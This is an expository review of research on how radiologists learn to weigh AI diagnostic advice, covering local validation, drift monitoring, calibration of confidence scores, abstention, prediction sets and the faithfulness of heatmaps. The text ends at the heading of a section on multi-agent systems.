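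Format may also explain why missed findings were so harmful in Taib and colleagues' study, where an unmarked mammogram could discourage a thorough search. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists had to consider a list of possible findings on every X-ray, whatever the AI's score. In those data, AI scores that were 20 to 40 points too low were associated with a 2.7-point reduction in the radiologists' error, while scores that were too high by the same amount were associated with a 2.9-point increase. Yu and colleagues caution that many factors affect these figures, so they don't show how radiologists reason.

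Measured over-reliance also depends on who decides that the AI was wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found over-reliance of 15.6% using the original labels on 50 images, but 7.8% using an independent reference standard on the 27 unambiguous images. Removing the ambiguous images could account for much of the drop. On the remaining 27, the new labels reclassified 101 cases of over-reliance as appropriate reliance, and 51 cases of appropriate reliance as over-reliance.

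Some experiments may find under-reliance because they ask for a first answer, which people are then reluctant to abandon, but that can't be the whole explanation. In designs 1 and 2, radiologists who had AI for their first set of scans had no earlier answers to defend. AI still brought their probabilities only 4 points closer to its own on average, the same as in the experiment as a whole.

Time pressure could make radiologists rely more on AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this in pathology, where doctors diagnose disease from tissue samples, and found that AI predictions influenced participants' judgements more when time was short. Agarwal and colleagues set no time limit, and their radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient. Radiologists with a long queue of unread scans may give AI more weight than those radiologists did, whether or not the AI is right.

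## How radiologists learn when an AI system is reliable

To give AI advice the right weight, a radiologist has to know how reliable it is. Some of that knowledge comes from the system's record: published trials, tests on local patients, monitoring after installation, and what the radiologist later finds out about individual patients. The rest has to come from the system's output, which may include a confidence score or a warning that the result for a particular scan is uncertain.

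### Published results and local tests

The Swedish mammography trial described earlier provides unusually strong published evidence because it followed women long enough to count interval cancers, which come to light between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 with the usual two radiologists. These counts include cancers that the software and the radiologists both missed. But the results describe a whole screening programme, so a radiologist can't use them to decide which of the software's marks to believe, and they may not hold for other patients or scanners.

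Hospitals can test software on their own patients before relying on it. *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System* tested software on mammograms from 338 patients in Japan. The software found 100 of 127 cancers, a sensitivity of 78.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 71% to 85%. A screening unit where 0.9% of exams show cancer would need about 14,000 consecutive exams to collect 127 cancers. It could use known cancers from its archive instead, but the result would then depend on which ones it chose. In the Japanese test, excluding ten cancers classed as "non-visible" raised the software's accuracy score from 0.90 to 0.93, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

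A local test can also lead a hospital to adapt the model. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, took a report-drafting model trained on more than 5 million chest X-rays and trained it further on over 150,000 of its own exams. Sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, with what the company calls a modest loss of specificity. Some of the gain may come from the adapted model reporting nodules more often. Test results for the original model no longer apply to the adapted one.

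### Slow and selective feedback

Radiologists find out whether an AI finding was right only if someone checks it by other means, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes Germany's screening programme, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and hold a consensus conference if either finds it suspicious. Only women the conference recalls have further tests. If the radiologists dismiss an AI mark that was a cancer, the cancer may go undetected until the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening, and the radiologists may never learn of it.

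Radiologists who judge the software only against their own readings get a distorted picture of its accuracy. Suppose 100 head CTs show bleeding and the software flags 90 of them. The radiologist agrees with 85 of the flags, wrongly dismisses the other five as false alarms, and finds five of the ten bleeds the software missed. The radiologist now knows of 90 bleeds, 85 of which the software flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 94% when it is really 90%. As a result, the radiologist trusts the software too much when it reports no bleeding and too little when it flags a bleed, and more experience of the same kind won't correct either belief.

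Following up disagreements, as suggested earlier, would correct both beliefs only if it included patients whom nobody recalled and the radiologists heard the results.

### Monitoring after installation

A system's reliability can change after installation because of changes in the patients, the scanners or the way staff work. Engineers call this drift. Radiologists who trust the system because of years of good results are then relying on outdated evidence. A software update can have the same effect, as tests of two versions in Würzburg showed.

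Many hospitals would not notice if an AI system became less accurate. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiology AI commonly runs without any monitoring. Where monitoring exists, radiologists label past scans by hand and compare the labels with the software's output. This takes a lot of work, so most checks cover small samples, in which a decline is hard to see. If software normally misses 10% of bleeds and a hospital checks 20 bleeds a month, it should expect two misses a month. Four misses could mean that the miss rate has doubled, but even at the normal rate, chance would produce four or more in about one month in eight.

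Language models can now extract diagnoses from finished reports, which makes it practical to check an AI system against more cases. But a report is not an independent check if the radiologist saw the AI's output before writing it, because greater over-reliance on the system will make it appear more accurate.

Fang and colleagues propose monitoring each scan as it arrives. Their system runs five other AI models on the same head CT and counts how many agree with the hospital's bleed-detection software. It needs no access to the software's inner workings, which vendors rarely provide. They tested it on 2,919 scans with software that the FDA had cleared:

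| Agreement among the five models | Software right | Software wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed with the software | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Agreement between the models is therefore useful evidence, but the monitoring method still missed 138 of the software's errors, or 23% of them. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* is too generous in emphasising that these misses occurred in only 4% of cases. Most of the missed errors involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding, which misled all six models.

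The value of the warnings depends on the prevalence of bleeding. Fang and colleagues warn the radiologist about a flag if no more than two of the five models agree with it, and about a clear result only if none do. For flags, the potential gain in accuracy exceeded the rate of false warnings at every prevalence they considered. For clear results, the gain clearly exceeded that rate only where 30% of scans showed bleeding. At a prevalence of 5%, the gain for clear results was 0.4% and the false-warning rate was 1.4%. These calculations assume that radiologists correct the errors the warnings point to, which the study did not test.

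The hospital could also use these counts to detect drift. If the five models usually agree with the software on most scans, but the share on which they agree falls over several weeks, the hospital has a reason to investigate before anyone has labelled a scan.

### What a tutorial can teach

A tutorial can give radiologists some of this knowledge before they use a tool. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 20 radiologists and trainees from seven Dutch hospitals, using software that finds lung nodules on CT. Everyone saw a tutorial with three example scans that included an obvious cancer, false alarms and missed nodules. Half of the participants also answered four questions about the software and received feedback. All 20 then read seven scans, first alone and then with the AI's advice.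 For half of them, the display also explained the AI's verdict by describing each nodule's size, density, edges and location. Combining the two tutorials with the two displays gave four groups of five.

The radiologists' average score on an 11-question test of what the software could and couldn't do rose from 5.7 before the tutorial to 8.6 after it. The version of the tutorial with questions was not measurably better than the one without. Scores did not change after the seven scans, so using the software taught the radiologists little that the tutorial hadn't.

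Ewals and colleagues measured the participants' trust with a 12-statement questionnaire. Trust did not change overall, but it fell among those who saw the nodule descriptions. Some of them had noticed that the AI gave different verdicts on nodules with similar descriptions. Ewals and colleagues suggest that the loss of trust may have been appropriate, since the model may have been inconsistent. However, the descriptions did not show what the model had based its verdicts on, because two expert radiologists had written them by hand, which the participants did not know.

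The AI's advice led the radiologists to change their follow-up recommendations in 12 of 140 readings. Seven changes turned a wrong recommendation into a right one, and one did the reverse. Neither the type of tutorial nor the display affected how often they changed their assessments. All seven patients had cancer, so greater caution was bound to look like an improvement. The study is good evidence that a short tutorial improves radiologists' knowledge of a tool, but it doesn't show that this knowledge helps them tell right advice from wrong.

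### What a confidence score means

A score from 0 to 100 may only rank scans from least to most suspicious, even though it looks like a probability. The manufacturer Hologic reports a study of its mammography software on 7,500 exams, 600 of them with cancer. Exams that scored 65 or more made up 11.6% of the total and contained 41.5% of the cancers, so about 29% of these high-scoring exams showed cancer. If the software performed equally well in a screening population where 0.9% of exams show cancer, about 4% of the high-scoring exams would show cancer.

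Verbal labels can mislead too. In Ewals and colleagues' study, a "high confidence" rating of malignancy meant a 38% chance that the nodule was malignant. The display gave this percentage, but radiologists said such figures were hard to interpret.

A hospital can check whether scores work as probabilities by drawing a reliability diagram. It groups past findings by score, then plots the average score of each group on the horizontal axis and the share that proved real on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are well calibrated, and points below it show overconfidence. Here is an invented example with 500 findings:

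| AI's score | Findings | Proved real | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 50% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

Findings scored at 95% are no more likely to be real than those scored at 80%, so a radiologist should treat them alike. The expected calibration error is 5 percentage points. This is the average gap between the score and the share of findings with that score that are real, weighted by the number of findings at each score.

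To be useful, scores need discrimination as well as a low calibration error, meaning that real findings get higher scores than false ones. Since 220 of the 500 findings are real, a model that scored every finding at 44% would have a calibration error of zero, but it would not help the radiologist decide which findings to believe.

Good calibration on average can also hide errors in a subgroup. Suppose that 20 of the 100 findings scored at 80% come from women with dense breasts, and only 10 of those are real. Among the other 80 findings, 70 are real. The diagram shows a perfect point at 80%, but the true frequencies are 50% for women with dense breasts and 88% for everyone else. A radiologist who reads the score as an 80% chance will trust it far too much for the first group. Separate diagrams for each group would reveal the problem, but with only 20 findings, the 95% confidence interval for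 that 50% runs from roughly 30% to 70%.

### Confidence that language models state

Vision–language models can include a confidence level in their answers, but it is often far too high. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on three sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. On the hardest set, MedGemma got 24% of the questions right, and its calibration error was 66 points.

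Senoglu and colleagues then had each model answer every training question ten times in each of four conditions, with the real image or a black one, and with the original answer options or altered ones. They trained the models to state confidence closer to the share of answers that were right, and to lower it when removing the image made the model less accurate. Across the three sets, MedGemma's average calibration error fell from 42 to 16 points. Its discrimination, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.55 to 0.69.

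The two measures did not always improve together. On the easiest set, another method had a lower calibration error than the new training (5 points against 18) but worse discrimination (0.69 against 0.93), because it gave most answers a score close to the model's average accuracy. On the hardest set, the new training cut the calibration error from 66 to 18 points but left discrimination at 0.51. The model stated lower confidence overall, which might stop a radiologist from trusting it blindly, but its scores still did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

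More capable models also make confident errors. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a benchmark in which 16 models diagnosed 200 radiology cases, rated their confidence and could answer "I don't know". A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero, so a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Radiologists scored 989 of a possible 2,000 points and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct diagnoses but scored lower than Claude Fable 5. The benchmark's developers say several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

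Radiologists seem to benefit from a model's confidence when it is informative. In the study of 10 readers and 100 chest cases that AuntMinnie described, readers made better use of a language model's advice when the model was more confident, though the effect was weaker among experts. Part of the effect may be automatic, because if confident advice is usually right, readers who accept it will usually be right too.

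### Software that abstains

Software can also withhold a verdict when its uncertainty is high. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study by Verboom and colleagues, who applied this to 41,469 past screening exams, using half to set the thresholds and half to test them. The AI decided alone when its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the rest.

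In *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, the AI made confident predictions on 38% of exams and left the rest to radiologists. Its accuracy was 0.96 on the confident predictions and 0.87 on the others, so it was less reliable when it was uncertain. This combined strategy would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, almost the same as the 6.7 that two radiologists found. It would have missed one cancer that the radiologists had detected, because the AI confidently classified the exam as normal. The AI's predictions were more often uncertain for younger women with dense breasts, so these women would benefit least from any saving in radiologists' time. All the exams came from one screening unit and one vendor's machines.

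At the RSNA meeting in December 2026, researchers presented a framework in which the radiologist reads every scan and the software shows how far to rely on its result. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes three zones. A positive AI result is reliable in the rule-in zone, a negative one is reliable in the rule-out zone, and radiologists are advised to use their own judgement in the uncertain zone. Mean sensitivity was 95% with this guidance (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without assistance. The share of negative results that were correct was 94.6%, 71.1% and 66.4% respectively.

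The comparison with unassisted reading implies that readers took part, but Hall doesn't give the number of readers or cases. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said that larger reader studies are needed. About a third of the mammograms that unassisted readers called negative showed cancer, so the set must have contained far more cancer than a screening programme would. Overall accuracy and specificity did not differ significantly from unassisted reading, so some of the gain in sensitivity may come from readers being more willing to recall women. To show that the zones improve calibration, the researchers would need to report whether readers followed the AI in the reliable zones and disregarded it in the uncertain one.

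*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) projects that such zones can improve radiologists' performance even when the AI is no more accurate than they are. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues found that measures of certainty can let people and AI perform better together than either does alone.

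### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of diagnoses that contains the right one with a guaranteed frequency, such as 90%. The usual method, conformal prediction, works with any model that gives each diagnosis a probability:

1. The hospital collects past cases with known diagnoses, for example 99 of them.
2. For each case it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high result means that the model did badly.
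3. It sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 15%.

If the model gives a new patient a 55% chance of pneumonia, 25% of fluid, 12% of a collapsed lung and 8% of a tumour, the set contains pneumonia and fluid. A larger set shows the radiologist that the model is less certain.

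The guarantee holds because the new patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking with the 99 past patients, and so has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. It requires new patients to resemble past ones, so drift can break it. It is also an average over all patients. If one group makes up four-fifths of patients, the sets can contain the right diagnosis for 95% of that group and only 70% of the rest, and still reach 90% overall.

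A guarantee that holds only on average, like overall accuracy, gives weak protection when a disease is rare. If 1% of women have cancer, software that lists only "normal" for every woman meets a 90% guarantee but misses every cancer. The hospital can avoid this by calculating a separate threshold from past patients who had cancer. Software that dismisses normal mammograms needs a guaranteed limit on missed cancers. *TRUST* (2026) builds the criterion for dismissal into the model's training, instead of considering it only afterwards.

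### When radiologist and model calibrate each other

Radiologists' confidence in their own answers also needs calibrating, because it affects when they defer to the AI. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) gave 11 consultant radiologists 100 brain MRI cases each. The radiologists saw only images taken without contrast dye and judged whether the tumour would light up after the dye was injected. They rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Later the same week they read the cases again with an AI model's prediction.

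With the model's help, the radiologists' accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.3%. Their average confidence rose from 7.1 to 7.6 when they were right and fell from 6.4 to 6.1 when they were wrong. Each additional point of confidence corresponded to a rise in accuracy of 5 percentage points without the model and 10.5 with it. On this scale, perfect calibration would be a rise of 10 percentage points.

Ruffle and colleagues also combined the model's predictions with the radiologists' answers and confidence. On its own, the model had the maximum confidence of 10 every time it was wrong. With the radiologists' input, its average confidence was 6.7 when it was wrong and 8.4 when it was right. Its accuracy rose only slightly, from 82.4% to 84.1%, so the main benefit was that its confidence now gave some indication of when it was wrong.

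The radiologists always read the images unaided first, so part of their improvement may have come from seeing the same images twice. Their confidence became better calibrated, but they were still about 8 points less accurate than the model alone, so they probably still gave it too little weight.

### Training and unaided skill

Radiologists in training have the least experience with which to judge AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* notes that residents are still learning to recognise patterns and to decide how suspicious a finding must be before they act. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, warns of "never-skilling", in which trainees who have AI from the start never fully develop some abilities. Wu recommends that trainees read scans independently before seeing the AI's assessment, discuss cases in which it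 was wrong, and learn which patients and images its developers used.

The danger is plausible, but Wu argues for it without presenting measurements, and calls for studies of how AI affects trainees' accuracy, speed of learning and independence. The reader experiments described so far cannot show whether the danger is real, because they compare reading with and without AI over only hours or weeks. A direct test would follow trainees who learn with AI and trainees who learn without it, then have both groups read new scans unaided. A hospital could also test its experienced radiologists without AI every year.

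A radiologist's expertise also affects how well some AI works. In the chest study that AuntMinnie described, GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when it received radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while the older GPT-4o was right in 27% when it had to read the images itself. GPT-5 was the better model and also had better input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptions. Still, a model that works from descriptions can't correct for a finding the radiologist failed to describe.

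Radiologists need to be able to judge a scan on their own to check an AI system's advice about it. If they lost that ability, monitoring would also suffer, because hospitals test the software against scans that radiologists have labeled. Regular sessions of reading scans without AI could show whether radiologists' skills are holding up and provide labels that the AI has not influenced.

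## What explanations of AI findings do to trust

A confidence score estimates how likely an AI finding is to be right, but doesn't show what in the image led to it. Many tools therefore add an explanation, most often a heatmap, which is a coloured overlay showing the parts of the image that most influenced the output. An explanation improves calibration if it leads radiologists to accept more right findings and reject more wrong ones. If they accept more of both, it has only increased their trust.

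### How Grad-CAM produces a heatmap

One of the most common methods is gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced. It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. By the last of these layers, the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid. For each cell of the grid, it holds numbers showing how strongly various learned patterns are present there. The method then has four steps:

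1. The software takes the output to explain, such as the score for pneumonia.
2. For each pattern, it calculates how much that score would rise if the pattern became slightly stronger, averaged over the grid. This is the pattern's weight.
3. In each cell, it multiplies the strength of every pattern by its weight and adds up the results.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the grid over the image and colours it.

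Suppose there are only two patterns, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their strengths are 4 and 1 scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and appears red. A cell where they are 1 and 5 scores −0.5, which becomes zero, so it stays uncoloured.

A heatmap is less precise than it looks. Many networks end with a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so on a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell is about 5 cm wide, much wider than a small nodule. Software also commonly scales the colours to the hottest cell in the image, which produces a red patch even when the AI's score is low.

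### What a radiologist can check

A heatmap lets a radiologist check where in the image the AI found its evidence. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes models for pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) that relied on the chest drains doctors use to treat it. Heat over a drain would be good reason to doubt such a finding. But Pesapane points out that a heatmap doesn't show why the model responded to an area. Heat over a lung nodule looks the same whether the model responded to the nodule's spiky edge or to a rib that crosses it.

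Other software explains a finding by showing example images with known diagnoses. The radiologist can check whether the new scan resembles them and whether they come from similar patients. In some models, similarity to stored examples determines the prediction. In others, the software finds the examples after the prediction, so a convincing match may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

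*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* distinguishes plausible explanations, which match what a clinician expects, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model computed. If a model relies on a chest drain to detect a collapsed lung, a heatmap that highlights the drain is implausible but faithful, and it exposes the model's mistake. A heatmap that highlights the edge of the lung instead is plausible but unfaithful, and it hides the mistake.

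### Whether heatmaps show what the model used

Nobody can tell whether a heatmap is faithful by looking at it, so researchers alter the model or the image and see how the heatmap changes. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* summarises a well-known study in which Adebayo and colleagues gradually replaced a model's learned parameters with random ones. Several methods still produced similar heatmaps, which suggests that the heatmaps mainly followed edges and textures in the image.

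Another test covers the highlighted area. If a pneumonia score drops from 0.90 to 0.30 when that area is covered, but only to 0.85 when an equally large area elsewhere is covered, the highlighted area influenced the score. However, the score may also drop because a blank patch makes the image unlike the images the model was trained on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cites research showing that filling areas with a fixed value can confound the results.

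*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applied three tests to heatmaps from medical vision–language models. One test hid 256 patches of each image in turn, and the other two compared the heatmaps with radiologists' outlines of the abnormality and with control boxes placed elsewhere. Every one of these models failed at least one test, but models trained specifically to classify chest X-rays passed all three. A heatmap from software that drafts whole reports may therefore deserve less weight than one from a narrow classifier.

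Heatmaps also often miss the lesion. In one mammography study covered by *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the expert-marked area only 41% of the time, compared with 30% and 35% for two related methods. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that seven heatmap methods all located 10 common abnormalities on chest X-rays less well than radiologists did. A misplaced heatmap is not enough reason to reject a finding, because the model may have used the wrong evidence or the map may misrepresent a model that used the right evidence.

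Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heatmaps can reveal individual errors in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two models on chest X-rays from one hospital and evaluated 303,768 decisions by each model, at that hospital and at other sites in the USA and in Vietnam. For each decision, they measured how concentrated the heat was in the relevant part of the chest. They added this measure to an error detector that already used the model's confidence. This never improved the detector by more than 0.011 on the 0.5-to-1 accuracy scale used earlier.

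For one model, well-placed heat was associated with correct answers at one hospital and with wrong answers at another. A radiologist who had learned to trust well-placed heatmaps at the first hospital could be misled at the second. However, Chapagai and colleagues tested a computed measure, and a radiologist might notice a drain or a label on the film that the measure doesn't capture.

Developers seldom run such tests. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis et al., 2026) reviewed 371 studies, of which 193 validated their explanations in some way. Of those, 104 relied on the judgement of experts or users, who can assess whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful. Another 74 mixed several methods, and only 10 relied on quantitative measures.

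### Boxes and example images on chest X-rays

Even a faithful explanation helps only if radiologists use it well. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment that Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2024. The experiment compared two kinds of explanation. Its participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, and three-quarters of the 220 were residents.

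Each participant opened eight chest X-rays and, after opening each one, saw a diagnosis from a simulated AI system. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong. Participants received either local or global explanations, chosen at random. A local explanation was a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. A global explanation was a typical image of the suggested disease, shown beside the patient's X-ray.

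| | Local (box) | Global (example image) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The difference between the groups was clear when the AI's advice was right, but could easily be due to chance when it was wrong. Participants who saw boxes also accepted the AI's diagnosis faster, whether it was right or wrong. They did not rate the advice as significantly more useful than the other group did, so they may not have noticed the boxes' influence. A questionnaire about trust could therefore fail to detect it.

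Across all readings, participants were right 76% of the time with boxes and 71% with example images. Copying every AI suggestion would have given about 75%, so the boxes did not make participants noticeably better than the AI alone.

The figures hint that the boxes helped some participants tell right advice from wrong, as well as making participants readier to follow advice. If the boxes had only made them readier to follow it, the discrimination index described earlier would have been the same in both groups, and accuracy with wrong advice should have fallen to about 15%, not the actual 23.6%, assuming every wrong diagnosis counts as accepting the AI's. However, only 429 readings involved wrong advice, too few to settle the question.

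When the AI's advice was right, boxes helped radiologists only if the AI stated low confidence, and helped non-radiologists only if it stated high confidence. Prinster and colleagues suggest that boxes shown with high confidence especially swayed non-radiologists, while radiologists were especially sceptical of example images shown with low confidence.

Three radiologists made the boxes and chose the example images by hand, for both correct and incorrect advice. The experiment therefore shows how doctors respond to well-made explanations, not to real Grad-CAM maps, which are blurry and sometimes highlight the wrong area. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether wrong advice does more harm with a box than without one.

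### Comparisons with unexplained advice

An earlier experiment, described in AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, did include advice without explanations. It gave 223 physicians chest X-rays with or without a visual annotation. Annotated AI advice led to the most accurate diagnoses, and non-radiologists gained most. But all the advice was correct, so whichever format persuaded more doctors to follow it would produce more accurate diagnoses.

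*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* provides better evidence that explanations can help radiologists catch errors. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, with either plain AI or AI that explained its output. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% with plain AI and 83.8% with explanations. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, which implies that specificity was about 68% with plain AI and 77% with explanations.

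Explanations helped radiologists dismiss false alarms but not find more lesions. One would expect this if explanations mainly help by showing where to look, since a heatmap may not highlight a lesion that the model overlooked.

### Heatmaps on mammograms

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart, first unaided, then with AI, and then with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The AI suggested a category similar to those of the BI-RADS scale. In 30% of the examinations, the researchers secretly moved its suggestion up or down by one category, which is hard to recognise as an error.

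For half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion before deciding. They followed the wrong suggestion in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. For the other half, they gave a first answer before seeing the suggestion, and the share of readings in which they wrongly revised that answer fell from 33.9% without heatmaps to 17.2% with them. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the least experienced pair improved most, with their rate of following wrong suggestions falling from 41.7% to 20.0% when they saw the AI's suggestion first.

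These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how much heatmaps would help in practice. The heatmaps came in the last round, when the radiologists were seeing each examination for the third time and had already worked with a system that was often wrong. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, memory or growing suspicion of the AI.

How the researchers created the errors could matter even more. They changed the suggested category but not the model that produced the heatmap. If they left the heatmaps as they were, a radiologist could see a high suspicion category beside a heatmap from a model that had found little, and the mismatch would reveal the error. When a real model errs, the category and the heatmap come from the same faulty calculation and are likely to agree. In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, radiologists had drawn boxes to fit the wrong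 diagnoses, and most participants got those cases wrong.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The raw counts imply that heatmaps cut the odds of following a wrong suggestion by 62%, but the researchers' adjusted model gives 44%. The study had two radiologists at each level of experience, so the larger gain among juniors could reflect individual differences. Half of the examinations showed cancer, and AuntMinnieEurope notes that the study shows the direction of the effect but not how often such errors happen in screening.

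Pesapane, who led the study, warns in a separate commentary on training that a heatmap can make an incorrect assessment feel more convincing. He recommends using heatmaps as a prompt to look again.

### When explanations feel convincing

Much of the research on explanations measures only whether clinicians say they trust the AI more. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* reviewed seven studies of medical imaging, four of which found that explanations were associated with higher stated trust. In one of them, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Higher trust is an improvement only if the clinicians had trusted the AI too little.

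Clinicians may trust an explanation because it resembles their own thinking, whether or not it reflects how the AI reached its finding, but the evidence for this is modest. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that clinicians who agreed with the AI's diagnosis trusted it slightly more when its reasons overlapped with theirs. The correlation was 0.087, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust. ESR's *Radiologists’ performance improved by algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures* describes a study of suspicious breast lesions in which trust depended mostly on how certain the algorithm appeared.

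Interviews in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* suggest that the explanation clinicians like best is not always the one that reveals a given error. The study compared three ways of explaining how AI had judged the spread of a cancer. Radiologists most trusted the explanation that resembled clinical reasoning, though it took more effort to absorb. Highlighting individual lesions helped them spot local mistakes, but not mistakes in how the AI used those lesions to determine the stage. They found the third, abstract format hard to interpret, but it lowered their confidence when it exposed errors in the overall decision.

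### Whether a doctor needs reasons

The demand for explanations rests partly on the view that doctors are responsible for the findings they act on and should be able to give reasons for them. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, argue that clinicians can't justify or contest recommendations they don't understand. A 2025 article from SIIM, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, adds that radiologists need understandable systems to obtain meaningful consent from patients.

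The philosopher Alex John London (2019) replies that medicine has never worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. They were justified by evidence that the drugs worked. Theories about mechanisms have often been wrong. If a hospital chose a less accurate model because it was easier to explain, some patients would have a diagnosis missed that the more accurate model would have caught.

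Durán and Jongsma (2021) reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. They argue that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, and that people can establish reliability without following every step. For software, evidence of reliability includes validation tests, checks that results hold up under changed conditions, the record of successes and failures, and the expert knowledge used to design it.

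Those who think doctors need reasons to trust a finding can answer that a process is reliable only for some kinds of cases, and that a doctor has to know whether the patient's case is one of them. Suppose software finds 95% of pneumothoraces in patients who already have a chest drain and 40% in those who don't. If 80 of 100 test patients with a pneumothorax have drains, the software finds 76 + 8 = 84 cases. Its overall sensitivity is 84%, but it misses 12 of the 20 patients who are still waiting for treatment.

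London's side can rightly reply that the remedy is a separate test on patients without drains, but somebody first has to suspect the drains, and heatmaps could help with that. This doesn't require every radiologist to understand every finding, because developers or hospital staff can look through hundreds of heatmaps, notice a pattern and then test it.

The comparison with aspirin also sets a higher standard than it may seem to. Drugs are judged by trials that measure patient outcomes, and Lunde's search found hardly any such evidence for AI devices. Unlike a drug's chemistry, an AI model's accuracy may change when a hospital buys a new scanner. London himself warns, as cited in SIIM's article, that people may mistake a model's predictive associations for causes and base treatment on them without validation.

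The two sides disagree less about responsibility than they first appear to. A radiologist can justify relying on software by telling a patient how often it has been right for similar people. That is a reason to trust the tool, but it doesn't explain what is visible on this patient's scan. Durán and Jongsma themselves hold that being justified in believing the AI's result is not enough to justify acting on it. For example, software may reliably identify a probable cancer, but whether to biopsy a frail patient depends on what the patient wants.

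Those who argue that AI systems should give reasons for their findings expect explanations to help doctors catch errors, and the chest X-ray results support this for false alarms. The tests of faithfulness count against relying on current heatmaps, because a heatmap that doesn't reflect how the model reached its finding gives a radiologist only the appearance of a reason. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that some researchers conclude that hospitals should prefer models designed to be interpretable from the start, at least where these perform as well as other models.

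The opposing view also has a practical weakness, because a system's good record may entitle a doctor to rely on it but doesn't show how much weight to give its advice on a particular scan. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment knew the AI's record but still combined its advice with their own readings incorrectly. Whether a patient is owed a reason is a moral question that would remain open even if explanations had no effect on accuracy.

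## Why systems of several AI agents are harder to judge

A heatmap explains the output of one model. In a multi-agent system, several models with separate roles pass results to one another, so a heatmap covers only one of the steps between the scan and the final report. Typically, an orchestrator selects the agents for each task. Some agents analyse the images with specialised software, and others read the patient's record, write the report or check it for mistakes and contradictions.

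### How RadAgents reads a chest X-ray

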